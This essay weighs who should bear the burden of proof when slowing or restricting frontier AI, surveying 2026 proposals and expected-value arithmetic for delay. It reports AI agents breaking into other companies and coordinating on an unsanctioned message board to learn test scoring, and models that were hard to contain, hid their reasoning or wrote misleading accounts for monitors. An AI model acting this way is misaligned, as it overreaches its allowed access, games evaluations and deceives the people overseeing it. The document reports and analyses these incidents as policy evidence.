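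The single sentence doesn't specify which scientists count or how many of them must agree. A skeptic can also object that scientists will never agree about a system that nobody is allowed to build. Physicists largely agreed that the collider was safe before it was switched on, but they had cosmic rays to study. AI researchers would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker models, and the prohibition might last for decades. The second condition requires public consent, which is not evidence of safety, because the public could reject a safe system or welcome a dangerous one.

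### From tools for slowing down to a slowdown

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for something milder than a prohibition. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

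METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A control argument that treated each agent as separate would have missed this. The attack seems to have been aimed at learning how the test was scored, so it is only weak evidence that a superhuman AI would try to seize power. It is much stronger evidence that developers can be wrong about whether their safeguards work, and that outside investigators can find out what happened if the company gives them access.

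A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by August 2, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the letter, saying the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

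This letter restricts nothing, so nobody has to supply evidence under it. Even a skeptic who expects never to need the tools for a slowdown could accept it as a precaution, unless they fear that governments will use the tools simply because they have them. But the signers don't say what evidence would show that a slowdown had become necessary, so the two sides would still have to argue about that later.

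In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow down now so that work on the risks has time to keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29.

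*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. It's a fair question, and the companies have since slowed down a little on their own. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Each company can prefer a world in which everyone slows down and still do better by racing, whatever the others do. Amodei later argued that one defector is enough to put the public at risk, and that only a law can make every company comply.

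In October Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted such a law. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, explains that the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The government would therefore have to prove its case, unless the bill says otherwise. Anthropic hasn't published the full draft, and Neely points out that the most important details are often in the definitions and the burden of proof.

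### The proposals of November 2026

A power to block releases may come too late, because a model can do harm before its release. On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) explained why many employees of the two companies doubt that anyone can safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Outsiders can't check these anonymous accounts, and the models don't yet surpass people in virtually every field, but the sources know the models better than any outside skeptic does. Anthropic replied that keeping a model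 internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would also cover models before their release. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. No one could use a much stronger new model to improve the next one until after a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human involvement.

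Amodei assigns the burden of proof in two ways. He would let the government block training or release if a model posed an "unacceptable risk", which suggests that an agency would first have to find such a risk. He would also have an agency block models that reach certain capability levels unless their safety and security have improved to match, so the developer would have to show the improvement. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) calls the combination close to a license to train.

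On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which says developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes their warning that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond human understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. Their principle puts the burden on developers more clearly than anything in Amodei's essay. But Downes (2026), in a comment of the same title, calls the OpenAI essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Parekh notes that it names no role for government and no means of enforcement, so a company could end up judging its own demonstration.

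| Proposal | What someone has to show | Who has to show it | Before which step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Whoever wants to build | Development |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | The government, in court | Blocking a release |
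| Amodei, November 2026 | An unacceptable risk | The government | Blocking training, internal use or release |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Safety and security that match the model's capability | The developer | Training or use above a threshold |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Sufficient safeguards | The developer | Passing each threshold |

Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small". The symmetry objection applies to that claim as much as to a skeptic's, at least for superhuman AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't argue for the claim. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't say what would change its mind.

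In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the waiting period but would prefer to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Enforcing such a cap doesn't require proof that a model is safe or dangerous. Amodei considered a cap in September and now prefers thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. The choice between caps and thresholds depends on how well anyone can measure safety, because thresholds mostly reward persuasive arguments if regulators can't yet tell a good safety argument from a bad one.

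### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets regulators to serve its own interests. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that the rules don't work for the many small models that businesses customize. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, and half that of a company with $20 million.

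This is a good argument against applying the rules to every small model. Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, so a bakery that adapts a small model would be unaffected if the law defined "frontier" sensibly. VandeHei and Allen reply to Sacks that smaller models are also risky, especially ones that people can download and modify. But that reply makes his worry more reasonable, because it suggests that regulators will want to cover those models too.

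The charge also fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, the standard in the final version of SB 1047. A company looking for protection would normally oppose both. The threshold in Anthropic's draft bill is more suspicious because, as Neely warns, companies that write their own rules tend to set standards they can already meet.

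Even a self-interested proposal can be a good one. Established airlines benefit when strict safety rules keep out cheap competitors, and the rules also prevent crashes. Sacks's objection is about who would pay for the rules. To reject the plan, he would also have to argue that the rules wouldn't reduce the danger, or that the danger is too small to justify their cost.

### Restrictions have victims too

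Other skeptics have a more general reason to put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should first make a compelling case that the invention will cause serious harm. He thinks that always guarding against the worst case would prevent the best outcomes from ever happening.

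Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would speed up such cures, some people will die because of a delay, though nobody will be able to name them as we can name the victims of a plane crash. Anyone who proposes a delay owes these people a reason. Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*) similarly wants light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

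The opposite default comes from the precautionary principle. In its mild form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. Environmentalists adopted a stronger form in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, where they declared that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. The 2025 statement applies much the same rule to superintelligence.

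The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. Building superhuman AI might cause a catastrophe, but banning it might mean that patients die of diseases it would have cured, or that a less careful country builds it first. Nobody can prove that either course is safe, so a rule that requires such proof prohibits both. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to guide decisions only because people neglect some of the risks.

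He is right, and supporters of a ban can't answer him just by repeating that superhuman AI is unproven. But his objection also counts against a default that considers only the victims of restrictions. Thierer's rule works well when the first accidents are small, because they provide the compelling case for restrictions in time to change course. With superhuman AI, the most compelling evidence of danger might be the catastrophe itself. Sunstein defends a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes like this, whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the harm the precautions could do.

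A delay is easier to reverse than an extinction, which is a reason to lean toward waiting. Skeptics can reply that restrictions often outlast the reasons for them, and that the deaths of patients whom advanced AI might have saved during the delay are also irreversible.

### When waiting pays

The comparison can be written as an inequality. Waiting pays if:

(risk if built now − risk if built later) × loss from a catastrophe > cost of the delay

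Suppose that building superhuman AI now has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that waiting five years would lower the chance to 4%. Waiting would then save 80 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If a superhuman AI that people controlled would prevent a tenth of those deaths, or six million a year, a five-year wait would lose 30 million lives, which is fewer than the 80 million it would save.

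The result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting reduces the risk:

| Risk if built now | Risk after five years | Lives saved by the change in risk | Lives lost to the delay | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 80 million | 30 million | Yes |
| 5% | 4.9% | 8 million | 30 million | No |
| 20% | 19.9% | 8 million | 30 million | No |
| 5% | 6% | −80 million | 30 million | No |
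| 0.1% | 0% | 8 million | 30 million | No |

With these numbers, a five-year wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.375 percentage points. Someone who fears AI a great deal can still have no reason to wait if nobody would use the time well, as in the third row. The last row shows that a skeptic's estimate of the risk can be low enough to justify refusing a long delay. But a skeptic who thinks waiting would remove a 0.1% risk should still accept a delay of up to 16 months. If waiting would remove a one-in-a-million risk, the limit is about half a day.

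The answer also depends on the other inputs. If superhuman AI would prevent half of all deaths, a five-year delay would lead to 150 million more deaths, and the first row would change to "no". If weaker AI could find many of the same cures during the wait, the delay would lead to fewer deaths. The example also leaves out everyone who might be born later. Counting them makes extinction far worse, so a much smaller cut in risk would justify the delay.

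We can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it from 5% to 4.5%, which saves 40 million lives and loses six million. Later years save fewer, and after about 18 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.75%, another year of waiting no longer saves more lives than it loses. If research reduces the risk by only a hundredth each year, the first year saves four million lives and loses six million, so waiting never saves more lives than it loses. Both sides therefore need evidence about how fast safety research makes progress, and the 2025 statement gives no estimate of it.

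### How much time the proposals would gain

Anthropic has begun a small version of Amodei's waiting period. It won't use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) adds that the company has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

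Lifland estimates how long such steps would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The last column applies the figure of six million lives a year from the example above.

| Step | Estimated delay | Cut in risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 4 weeks | About 0.006 percentage points |
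| 60- to 90-day wait | About 3.5 to 5 months | About 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points |

Lifland thinks the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because research continues in the meantime.

Short waits are easy to justify because little is lost, but a four-week wait helps only if the developers learn something useful in that time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who has to stop, not just slow down. Stopping is clearly right if the fog will lift, but the choice is harder if it won't and a passenger needs a hospital. Häggström would then have to say how anyone could find the road, which for AI means explaining what researchers would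 do during a pause that they can't do now.

Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead will last. If the negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

A delay by one country can increase the risk, because a less careful rival might build superhuman AI first. In the earlier example, a five-year wait lowers the risk from 5% to 4% but leads to 30 million deaths. If the risk from the rival's AI would be 8%, waiting saves lives on balance only if the chance that the rival builds it first is below about 16%. Amodei would try to keep that chance low by denying China advanced chips, and Lifland by reaching an agreement with China. A skeptic who expects both approaches to fail has a good argument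 against one country waiting alone, even if superhuman AI is as dangerous as its critics fear.
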